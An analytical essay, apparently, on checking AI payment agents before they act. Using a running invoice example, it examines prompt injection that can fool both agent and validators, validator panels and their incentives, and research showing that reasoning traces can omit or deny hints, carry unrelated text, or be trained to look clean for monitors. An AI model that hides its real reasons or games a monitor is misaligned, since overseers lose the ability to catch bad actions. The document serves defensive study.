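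CaMeL separates the trusted sequence of steps from untrusted data and restricts where that data may go. For the fund, a planner would fix the steps before the invoice is opened: read the amount, compare it with the order, and pay the supplier if they match. A command in the invoice couldn't add a payment or remove the comparison.

The invoice would still supply the amount, so the separation protects the fund from a false amount only if one of the fixed steps checks that figure against another source. This approach also suits routine payments better than open-ended work, where the agent can't know the next step until it has read the document. Spending limits cap the loss in either case.

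### Validators who read the same invoice

A validator who reads the altered invoice sees a bill for 8,000 USDC and a trace that correctly explains why the fund should pay it. She may find no fault in the reasoning, because the only error is in the invoice.

If the validators are language models, a hidden command can work on them too. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks from their competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A different model may therefore catch a crude attack, but an attack that fools a resistant agent has a good chance of fooling its validators too. This evidence is indirect because the researchers tested whether attacks caused harmful actions, not whether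 they changed a model's verdict on another agent's work.

Withholding the invoice from validators would protect them from commands in it, unless the trace repeats those commands. But validators would then have only the agent's account of what the invoice says. It is better to give them evidence that the invoice's sender couldn't alter, such as the fund's own order for 800 USDC.

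## Panels of validators that judge the reasoning

Suppose the invoice is genuine, but the fund's agent compares it with the wrong order and concludes that 8,000 USDC is due. The inference proof, the attestation and the hash would all be valid, because the right model did write this reasoning. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the trace and judge it, and some protocols pay validators to do so. TRUST, which Huang and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and expanded in April 2026, is among the most detailed of these protocols.

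### From a trace to a verdict

A language model first splits the trace into parts and arranges them in a graph with five levels. For the fund's payment, the graph might contain these parts:

| Level | Example | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether to pay this invoice | Model or person |
| Strategy | Compare the invoice with the order | Model or person |
| Tactic | Match quantities and prices line by line | Model or person |
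| Step | "Everything billed was ordered, so the full amount is due" | Model, or a person if the step is hard |
| Operation | 40 × 200 = 8,000 | Program |

The graph also records which parts depend on which. The validators then vote on each part:

1. A contract picks validators at random. Those with a larger stake are more likely to be chosen.
2. Each validator posts a hash of their vote (pass or fail) and a secret random value.
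3. After a deadline, the validators reveal both, and the contract checks them against the hashes. Anyone who doesn't reveal a vote forfeits their stake for that round.
4. The part passes if the validators who approve it hold at least 66% of the panel's stake.
5. The contract adds up the parts that passed, weighted by type or importance. The trace passes if the total reaches a set share β of the maximum.
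6. Validators who voted with the consensus earn a reward, and the others may lose part of their stake.

Steps 2 and 3 are commit–reveal voting, which stops validators from copying votes already on the ledger. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes the same method for language models that grade each other, because outsiders can't otherwise verify an operator's claim that the grading was blind.

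In this scheme, a validator with a larger stake is more likely to be chosen for a panel and has a heavier vote. A validator that holds two thirds of a panel's stake therefore decides the result alone.

Nobody votes on how the model split the trace. If its summary of a step leaves out the order number, the validators can't notice that the agent used the wrong order. The model does make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the graph has 15 parts, but the model's tally of who judges them adds up to 14.

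### The probability that a sound step passes

Let *k* be the number of validators who judge a part and *q* the number of correct votes required, which is 66% of *k* rounded up. Each validator is malicious with probability ρ and then always votes wrongly. An honest validator votes wrongly with probability ε. Huang and colleagues calculate the probability of at least *q* correct votes as

*p* = Σₘ C(*k*, *m*) ρᵐ(1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻ᵐ *Q*(*m*).

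The sum runs over *m*, the number of malicious validators, and C(*k*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* of the *k* validators. Each term multiplies the probability of exactly *m* malicious validators by *Q*(*m*), the probability that at least *q* of the remaining *k* − *m* vote correctly. The formula counts each validator's vote equally, although the protocol weights votes by stake.

There is a shorter way to get the same number. Any one vote is correct with probability *a* = (1 − ρ)(1 − ε), so *p* is the chance of at least *q* successes in *k* attempts. For five people with ρ = 10% and ε = 30%, *a* is 0.63 and *q* is 4, which gives

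*p* = 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵ ≈ 0.39.

In the 2026 version, Huang and colleagues report 0.847 for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula. The formula implies that such a panel would fail to approve six out of ten sound steps. Panels of five models do better, at 98%, because the theory assumes that a model is wrong only 5% of the time and never malicious. It also assumes that programs that check arithmetic are always right.

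The programs also make the theoretical result for whole traces look good. If 65% of the parts are arithmetic, 28% go to models and 7% to people, about 95% of the parts of a sound trace should pass, well above the recommended β of 0.55 to 0.75. But this averaging can hide a fatal mistake. With ten equally weighted parts and β = 0.7, a trace passes even if the validators reject three of them, so a trace with nine correct sums could pass despite one comparison with the wrong order.

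The 2026 version also requires every part on the path from the goal to the answer to pass. This closes the gap but rejects more sound traces. If a sound trace has ten parts on that path, each judged by five models, all ten pass only about 80% of the time.

The paper's main theorem, the Safety-Profitability Guarantee, states that with suitable settings sound traces rarely fail, honest validators profit and malicious ones lose money. It sets no limit on how often flawed traces pass, which would cost the fund 8,000 USDC. The proof also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum strays from its average. The proof uses the variance of the total where the inequality needs the sum of the squared weights. That sum is at least four times as large, so the theorem's safety margin is too small by a factor of at least two.

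### How well the panels did in tests

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 200 reasoning samples in which every step was already labelled correct or incorrect. They flipped up to 20% of the votes to imitate dishonest validators.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | With 20% of votes flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4 | 63.4 |
| Majority vote of models | 68.7 | 61.4 |
| Best single model | 67.7 | 60.5 |

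The paper claims that TRUST's lead grows as more votes are corrupted, but its lead over the majority vote shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0. TRUST's result with 20% of votes flipped also varied by 3.8 points between runs. An attacker would aim false votes at the one step that decides the payment rather than spread them evenly.

A second test used 200 questions to check whether models favour their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces 44.4 percentage points more often than those of another model, yet it was also the most accurate validator, at 60.9%. TRUST's accuracy was 34.1%, which is worse than random guessing if the verdicts were simply pass or fail. The paper describes TRUST as free of bias but reports no bias score for it. The score compares how often a model approves its own traces with how often it approves others', so it isn't defined for a mixed panel.

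The third test combined programs and models with 15 doctoral students in computer science, who judged reasoning about 10 school mathematics problems. TRUST achieved an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone and at most 0.50 for single models. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were right with the share of relevant cases that were found, and a perfect score is 1. This is the most encouraging result, but with only 10 problems, a few different verdicts could change it considerably.

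The 2026 version repeats the main scores without a new experiments section, but it mentions 30 participants in the human studies instead of 15. It adds a table for agents that need the panel's approval before sensitive actions, in which the share of harmful actions falls from 8.2% to 0.4%. Huang and colleagues give few details of this test. They report an average delay of 340 milliseconds but put a typical audit at 7.5 seconds, so the panel can have examined only about one action in 22. No independent replication of TRUST seems to have appeared.

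The single models were wrong on 32–48% of their verdicts, far above the 5% that the theory assumes. Five independent validators as accurate as the best of these models would reach the required four correct votes only 48% of the time. The theory also assumes that validators make their mistakes independently, and that the correct vote is known when the protocol pays them.

### What splitting the trace costs

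Splitting a trace keeps it confidential, because each validator receives only one part and, in the 2026 version, the parts directly above it. The protocol encrypts each part with a separate key and mixes traces from several companies, so validators can't easily tell whose reasoning they are reading. This protection weakens if one operator holds many validator identities and receives many parts of the same trace.

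The validators also lose context. Suppose the agent correctly notes in one part of the trace that the fund paid invoice 117 last week, and correctly finds in another that the invoice matches the order. A validator who sees only the second part has no reason to object to a second payment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors spanning several parts may escape detection. They expect the recorded dependencies to help, but in this example the agent overlooked the connection, so the dependency graph may not contain it.

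TRUST's performance depends heavily on where the traces are cut. In the study with students, its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.40 when the researchers cut the traces at random or into pieces of fixed length. Most single models scored higher, at 0.50, on whole traces, so badly split traces were harder to judge than unsplit ones.

The splitting also takes time. According to the 2025 version, it has five steps, each of which can take a general-purpose model 30 to 90 seconds, so the vote may not start for 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. The 2026 version gives 2.1 seconds for the whole split but doesn't explain the improvement. It allows 0.4 seconds for finalising the verdict, although it records verdicts on Ethereum, which adds a block only every 12 seconds. Human validators need minutes or hours and cost between $1 and $10 per judgement, which is acceptable for an 8,000 USDC invoice.

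To reduce the delay, Huang and colleagues suggest assigning more validators than necessary and counting only the fastest answers. This would make the judgements worse, because a validator who approves without reading will usually be among the fastest.

### Five validators with the same blind spot

Suppose five validators each judge wrongly 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least three are wrong with probability

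10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Now suppose half of each validator's errors are common to all five. In 5% of cases, the question fools everyone. In the other 95%, each validator errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95 ≈ 5.3%, which keeps the individual error rate at 10%. A wrong majority is then very rare in those cases, about 0.13%, but the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1%.

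The panel is wrong almost six times as often as before, although each validator is just as accurate. Adding a hundred more validators wouldn't bring the error rate below 5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such panels contain. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then *k* judges are worth

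*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. On the main dataset, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. However many similar judges one adds, *n* can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. In the example with five validators, the correlation is 0.47, somewhat higher than in this dataset.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, which makes the task unusually hard to score. But the panel also did not clearly beat its best member on an easier dataset or on a different kind of question.

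Other recent studies found similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

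Huang and colleagues recognise that errors may be correlated and recommend validators from different model families. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. A fund that picks the five best models may therefore pick five that make similar errors.

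*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit on what adding voters can achieve and recommends examining the reasoning instead of counting answers. But models that examine reasoning can also share errors, as the judges in these tests do.

Adding a different kind of check seems more useful than adding another model. A program that looks up the order number and compares the amounts doesn't share the models' misreadings, and people share fewer of them. On Kohli's main dataset, the human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges. A panel of similar models still has one advantage over a single model, because an attacker has to bribe or hack several validators instead of one.

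### Paid to agree

A validator can also approve every part of a trace without reading it, which Huang and colleagues call rubber-stamping. They estimate that 70–85% of the parts of a typical trace are correct, so a validator who does this is usually right.

In their example, a vote with the consensus earns 6 units. A vote against it costs 8 units if the protocol slashes the validator, which happens at most half the time, for an average loss of 4. Assume that the consensus is always right. The average earnings per part are then:

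| Validator | Agrees with the consensus | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, is wrong 30% of the time | 70% | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.0 |
| Approves everything | 70–85% | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.0 |

Rubber-stamping pays validators at least as well as careful work and takes no time. Reputation doesn't correct this, because it measures how often a validator agrees with the consensus. A rubber-stamper who agrees 85% of the time ends up with a better reputation than a careful validator who agrees 70% of the time. In the paper's simulation, validators who vote at random lose money, but with the payments in its worked example they would make a small profit.

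Validators who approve everything make a panel much more likely to pass flawed reasoning. Suppose five people judge a flawed step, and four approvals are enough to pass it. If all five read carefully and each independently errs 30% of the time, the step passes 3% of the time. If two of them approve everything instead, it passes when at least two of the other three are wrong, which happens 22% of the time.

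Huang and colleagues propose planting errors to catch validators who approve work without checking it. The protocol would mix parts containing known mistakes, such as wrong sums or misapplied laws, into the ordinary work. These validators would miss all the mistakes, including many that a careful validator would find. The researchers didn't test this idea.

With the payments above, a rubber-stamper who agrees on 85% of the ordinary parts would still earn more than a careful validator unless planted errors made up about 18% of all parts. If they made up only 1%, the average penalty for missing one would have to exceed 200 units, and careful validators would sometimes pay it too. Someone also has to write the errors, make them look like real work and keep the answers secret. In VeriLLM, the inference protocol described earlier, Wang and colleagues give checks and ordinary requests the same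 format so that workers can't tell them apart. VeriLLM also uses hidden states to expose lazy checkers, but careful reading leaves no comparable evidence, since anyone can write "pass" without doing it.

Validators can still copy each other under commit–reveal voting if they share their votes privately before committing. One operator can also hold five seats and run the same model for each, so the five votes reflect only one opinion.

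Even a careful validator has a reason to vote against her own judgement. Suppose she finds a subtle error and expects an 80% chance that the majority will miss it and approve. On average, approving earns her 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 units, while rejecting loses her 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 units. The protocol pays her to predict the majority, and her incentive to approve grows as the others become more likely to miss the error, which is when the fund most needs her to reject.

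Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for cases where nobody knows the right answer. One version rewards two validators for agreeing on the same part of the reasoning and subtracts how often they would agree on unrelated parts. A validator who approves everything agrees equally often in both cases and earns nothing. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) describes earlier work that uses peer prediction against validators who don't bother to check. Such rules can make it worthwhile for validators to read the reasoning, but they would also reward two models for making the same mistakes, which look like agreement based on real evidence.

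A large enough bribe would outweigh these payments. The malicious validator in the theorem votes wrongly every time and soon loses money. A sensible attacker would vote honestly on every other step and lie only on the one that releases 8,000 USDC. At the payments above, that lie costs at most 14 units in lost reward and penalty. Huang and colleagues rely on reputation, secret votes and random selection against such attackers. Random selection is probably the most useful, because it makes it hard for an attacker to get enough seats on the right panel.

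### Bonds, duels and unchallenged traces

Blum's *Cortex Protocol* replaces the panel with a challenger and a financial stake. An agent publishes a structured trace that includes its assumptions, its confidence and the weakest links in its argument, and deposits a bond in ETH. A challenger does the same task and tries to show in a "duel" that the agent's reasoning is flawed or weaker than the challenger's own. If the challenger succeeds, they take the bond. The contracts run on Base, and a demonstration with three agents included bonded traces and completed duels. The project began at a hackathon in 2026, and its record lists the model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author.

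The project's description doesn't explain who decides a duel. This is the central difficulty, because a contract can settle a dispute about computation by executing a single arithmetic step, but no equivalent step exists for a dispute about reasoning. A person or panel has to judge which argument is better, and is subject to the errors and incentives described above.

Blum calls a trace's survival a "truth predicate" and describes trust as what remains after all profitable attacks have failed. But as with re-running a model, challengers have a reason to look only if it pays. Suppose 5% of traces are flawed, it costs $2 to examine one, and a challenger who examines a flawed trace wins half the time. Examining traces then pays only if the bond exceeds

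$2 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $80.

With a bond of $50, a flawed trace may be accepted because nobody checked it. An agent can also make its trace harder to challenge by making it long and confusing.

How much survival shows depends on the probability *s* that someone successfully challenges a flawed trace. If a fraction *f* of all traces is flawed and sound ones always survive, the fraction of flawed traces among the survivors is

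*f*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *fs*).

For *f* = 5%, this is still 5% if nobody checks, 2.6% if *s* is 50%, and 0.5% if *s* is 90%. The ledger records that nobody won a challenge, but not how many people checked. The fund therefore learns very little from an unchallenged trace unless it knows that capable challengers examined it.

Surviving an actual duel is better evidence, provided the challenger was trying to win. But an operator can challenge his own agent from a second wallet and lose on purpose by arguing badly. He pays any loss to himself, and the agent gains a public record of having survived an attack.

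### Checking an action before it happens

ThoughtProof sells quick verdicts without a public panel. The announcement by its partner SKALE Network describes two services. Sentinel checks an action before the agent carries it out, takes less than 10 seconds and costs $0.003. The slower service, RV, has two models from different families debate whether the agent's claims and reasoning are correct. It takes about 30 seconds and costs $0.02. Both services can record their verdicts on a ledger, where a contract could read them.

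The advertised accuracy of 97–98% mentioned earlier is for RV. The vendor claims 83% for Sentinel. It also reports no "false allows" for either service in any benchmark run, meaning that neither approved something it should have blocked. The announcement doesn't name the benchmarks, give the number of cases or identify any outside party that checked the results. It lists open evaluation tools as a future plan.

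If every check ends in "allow" or "block", Sentinel's errors are all false alarms. They would make up 17% of its verdicts, and if half the test cases were harmless, it would have blocked 34% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a fund that pays 1,000 genuine invoices a month would have to review hundreds of blocked payments by hand. RV would block far fewer, and at two cents per check, the fund could afford to use it on every invoice.

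The strength of the claim of no false allows depends on the number of harmful cases in the tests. By the same calculation as for the auditing firm's clean test, a test of 100 harmful cases with no misses is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%. That limit also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying new wordings, at only $0.02 per attempt with RV.

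## Whether the written reasoning shows what drove the action

Suppose a panel correctly finds no mistake in the reasoning trace for the 8,000 USDC payment, and an inference proof shows that the advertised model wrote all of it. The fund still doesn't know whether the agent made the payment for the reasons given in the trace.

People often don't ask whether the written reasoning shows what drove the action. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought (the usual research term for reasoning traces) also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

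### Two agents with the same trace

Agent A compares every invoice with its order and pays only if they match. Agent B has learned from past records that the fund always pays this supplier, so it pays whatever the invoice contains. It still writes a comparison before paying because the past records contained one. Today's invoice matches the order, so both agents write the same true sentences and request the same payment.

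An inference proof would be valid for either agent. It shows that *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*) for today's invoice, but the agents differ only in how they would handle a different invoice. The proof covers every multiplication in the model, including those that decided the payment, but it doesn't show which part of the input mattered.

The invoice can affect the payment request through the trace, or directly, because the invoice is still in the transcript when the model writes the request. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control vehicles, calls a model mechanistically faithful only if the whole effect passes through the trace. In such a model, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" in the trace makes the vehicle turn right, even though the camera image still suggests going straight, but an ordinary language model is not guaranteed to follow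 an edited trace in this way.

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on an action passes through the agent's reasoning trace and how much bypasses it. Suppose an invoice's small print includes a line saying that the fund's director wants it paid today. The agent pays doubtful invoices 90% of the time with the line and 20% without it, so the line adds 70 percentage points. A tester then leaves the line in the invoice but replaces the trace with one that the agent wrote without seeing the line. If the agent now pays 60% of the time, 40 of the 70 points bypassed the trace and 30 went through it.

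Even those 30 points may leave no visible sign in the trace. The line may have led the agent to list only the facts in the supplier's favour, without mentioning the director. The trace would then have driven the payment, but a reader couldn't tell that the line had influenced what the agent wrote.

Sometimes the trace visibly contradicts the action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for agents that name a risk in their trace but still make the forbidden tool call. A validator can catch this by comparing the trace's conclusion with the request. Agent B's trace agrees with its request, so this comparison wouldn't expose it.

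### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up the real cause of a model's answer, so they supply one by adding a hint towards a particular answer. They ask the same question with and without the hint, pick out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, which changed the answers but did not appear in the traces. One example of such a feature, given in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), is an answer attributed to an authority. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some later models used a hint but produced text denying they had seen one.

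In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed trace can still omit what influenced the answer.

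Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

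A simpler keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. This goes beyond the evidence, since a short answer may leave out the hint only because of its length. Either way, a protocol that records only the agent's closing justification can miss an influence that the trace acknowledges.

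The percentages also depend on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, and newer scores correct for this. Suppose an agent approves an invoice in 80% of runs with a hint and 20% without it. At least 60 of every 80 approvals, or 75%, are then due to the hint. If a monitor (a second model that reads the trace) attributes 60% of the approvals to the hint, the score described in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) is

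0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

The correction works only for averages, so the fund can't use it to determine whether today's approval is one of the 60 or one of the other 20.

### Cutting and altering the trace

Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model this way on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In a second test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

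In one problem, the written steps clearly affected the model's answer. The problem states that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The reasoning trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. It also raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while the model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without it. On a set of logic questions, however, the answers depended strongly on the trace but accuracy barely improved.

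Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with dots. This didn't improve accuracy, so the trace's benefit didn't come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the trace made little difference, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. These results are for a 2023 model. On most of the tasks, larger models produced less faithful traces than smaller ones.

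*Project Ariadne* (2026) adapts the method to agents. A tester replaces one step with a contradictory one and re-runs the agent from that point. For the fund, the tester could change "the order is for 8,000" to "the order is for 800" and see whether the agent still asks to pay 8,000.

If the agent makes the same request after a number in its written reasoning is changed, the written comparison may have had no effect on the request. But the agent may also have reread the order, noticed the false step and corrected it, which is what the fund would want. If the request changes, the agent might be reacting to any disturbance and not to the number. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds a control. One version of a task changes an intermediate value, and a program calculates what the answer should now be. Another version rewords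 the text without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. If the model's answer changes to the calculated one in the first version and stays the same in the second, the model is probably using the value.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which altering a reasoning step stopped having an effect 70–85% of the way through the trace. The final sentences, where an agent sums up why a payment is justified, may therefore come too late to influence the decision to pay.

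### When leaving something out is harmless

A trace can omit an influence and still be useful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because no short text can list everything that affected a large computation. They gave hints to three small models, and the usual test classified at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. But replacing those traces with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint, so the traces had still influenced it.

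The researchers also generated many traces for each question. With a hint attributed to a professor, the probability that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than misleading. For a gate that sees one trace, it is less comforting. If each trace independently mentions the hint with probability *p*, then

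1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.9

gives *p* ≈ 13%. The other two models stayed below 50% even with 16 traces, and for two less conspicuous hints, extra traces hardly helped.

The better argument for traces is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a difficult task. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that traces might contain enough information to monitor models in practice. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, not as a complete account of the model's thinking. Similarly, a person who needs paper to multiply two long numbers leaves a useful record of the calculation.

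In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested whether the written reasoning of 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mentioned the hints they followed. When a hint gave the answer outright, the rate of following it without mentioning it was above chance for every model, and 38 percentage points above chance for GPT-5.5. When a hint required a calculation, the rate was at most 5 points above chance, and models that used the hint usually wrote out the calculation.

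Models often wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it without written reasoning. Dhoot notes that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against monitors. It is also unclear whether models ignored some difficult hints because they couldn't solve them or because they were less inclined to follow them.

Comparing one invoice with one order is easy, and an agent can probably do it, or skip it, without written steps. The trace is likely to be better evidence for a complicated decision, such as reconciling a year of payments across several currencies, because the agent needs intermediate results.

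### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what a model did, here from its trace. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because the trace only has to reveal the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that planted influences, checked whether reasoning traces showed the steps needed for a solution, and compared traces with measurable properties of the result, such as cheating on a coding task. A monitor can't score well by flagging everything, because the score counts both catching bad cases and clearing good ones.

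Most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out evidence, including more traces that were empty or almost empty. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In both, planted influences shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces looked independent of them. A validator reading such a trace for a payment would find a plausible justification but no sign of the real influence.

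The final answers sometimes revealed more than the reasoning trace. In two tests, including the one on health questions, Astra's answers mentioned the planted influence more often than Sol's did. A protocol that records only the trace would miss those mentions.

Astra also has much more control than Sol or GPT-5.5 over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI told models to do things like avoid certain words or think about something else. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told not to reason about a history question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. An inference proof for that trace would be valid, even though the text is unrelated to the answer.

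*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that greater control doesn't always make a model less monitorable, because the relationship depends on the kind of control and the monitoring test. But Astra also needs written steps less than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra, working without a trace, has a 50% success rate on mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If this ability carries over to office work, traces are good evidence for a shrinking range of tasks.

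OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide difficult reasoning inside unrelated text, which supports the view that demanding tasks still leave a readable record. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. A less informative trace therefore makes bad behaviour harder to recognise, but doesn't imply that the behaviour is worse.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before writing a word. Several safety experts told the magazine they mainly worried that other companies would take this technique further. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its trace.

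### The ledger may contain only a summary

All these tests assume that somebody can read the trace, but the agent's operator can't do so with many commercial models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that customers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, which is switched off by default for the newest models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also describes giving users only summaries. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is an exception, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* shows developers how to return its full trace.

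If the fund's agent uses such a service, the hash on the ledger covers only a summary of the reasoning, or an empty field. The summary may be accurate, and Anthropic says it preserves the key ideas. But if Claude wrote "the invoice tells me to skip the comparison" and the summary leaves this out, a validator would judge the reasoning without seeing its most important sentence.

An inference proof could cover the raw trace, which the fund can't see, but the summary would need a second proof for the model that wrote it. Even the second proof would show only that the summarising model ran correctly, not that the summary is good.

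Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning so that Claude can continue from it later. The operator could commit to the original reasoning by posting a hash of this copy before the payment. But no display setting returns the raw text, so an auditor could read it only if Anthropic decrypted the copy.

Summaries can also be missing. OpenAI reports that in the Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% were absent on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A gate that requires a readable trace would have blocked many of those actions, while one that treats a missing trace as harmless would have allowed them without checking any reasoning.

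### When the gate rewards the text

A gate that judges traces gives operators a reason to produce traces that pass. Suppose an agent makes 100 payment requests that the fund should refuse. In half of them it writes its real reason, and in the other half a clean justification. A panel rejects 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so it stops

45 + 5 = 50

of the requests. The operator then trains the agent on the panel's verdicts, and the share of clean justifications rises to 95%. The panel now stops only

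4.5 + 9.5 = 14.

The agent makes as many bad requests as before, but more of its requests are approved. An operator who can't train the model can get a similar effect by rewriting the prompt until more requests pass.

Experiments suggest this is a real risk. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for answers reachable by exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites another study in which training that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. A panel's verdict depends on the text, while the rewards in these studies did not have to, so a panel puts more direct pressure on the wording. None of these experiments involved a gate on a ledger, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

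Keeping the reasoning trace out of the reward may not stop a model from gaining more control over it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, yet the model's control over them grew during training. The company is still investigating the cause.

Training can also help the fund. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes earlier attempts to make traces more informative using edited examples and rewards based on what a monitor can detect. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses rewards to train a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. A correct decision earns 1 point, or 1.3 if finishing the trace leads to a different decision from cutting it short. This encourages the model to use its trace, but the model could also earn the extra 0.3 by putting off its choice until the last sentence. The extra reward doesn't depend on whether the trace gives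 the true reason for the decision.

The simplest precaution is to use the panel's verdicts to stop payments but never to train the agent. This is hard to enforce on a public ledger, because the operator can combine the verdicts with the agent's traces to make a training set. The fund could insist on a model whose weights it knows and check them with an inference proof, but the operator could still change the prompt.

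### What independent testers could add

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence should test whether they represent the model's decision process. A protocol could pay independent validators to do this, if they had the necessary access:

| Test | Access it needs | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a suspected cause from the input and repeat the run | The agent with its prompt, tools and settings | That no other cause was at work |
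| Alter the trace and let the agent continue | The raw trace and a way to insert an edited one | That the original trace names every important cause |
| Predict the decision from the model's internal values | The weights, or the provider's help | That the model uses what the test detects |
| Change those internal values and watch the action | The weights and control of the computation | That the result holds for other invoices |

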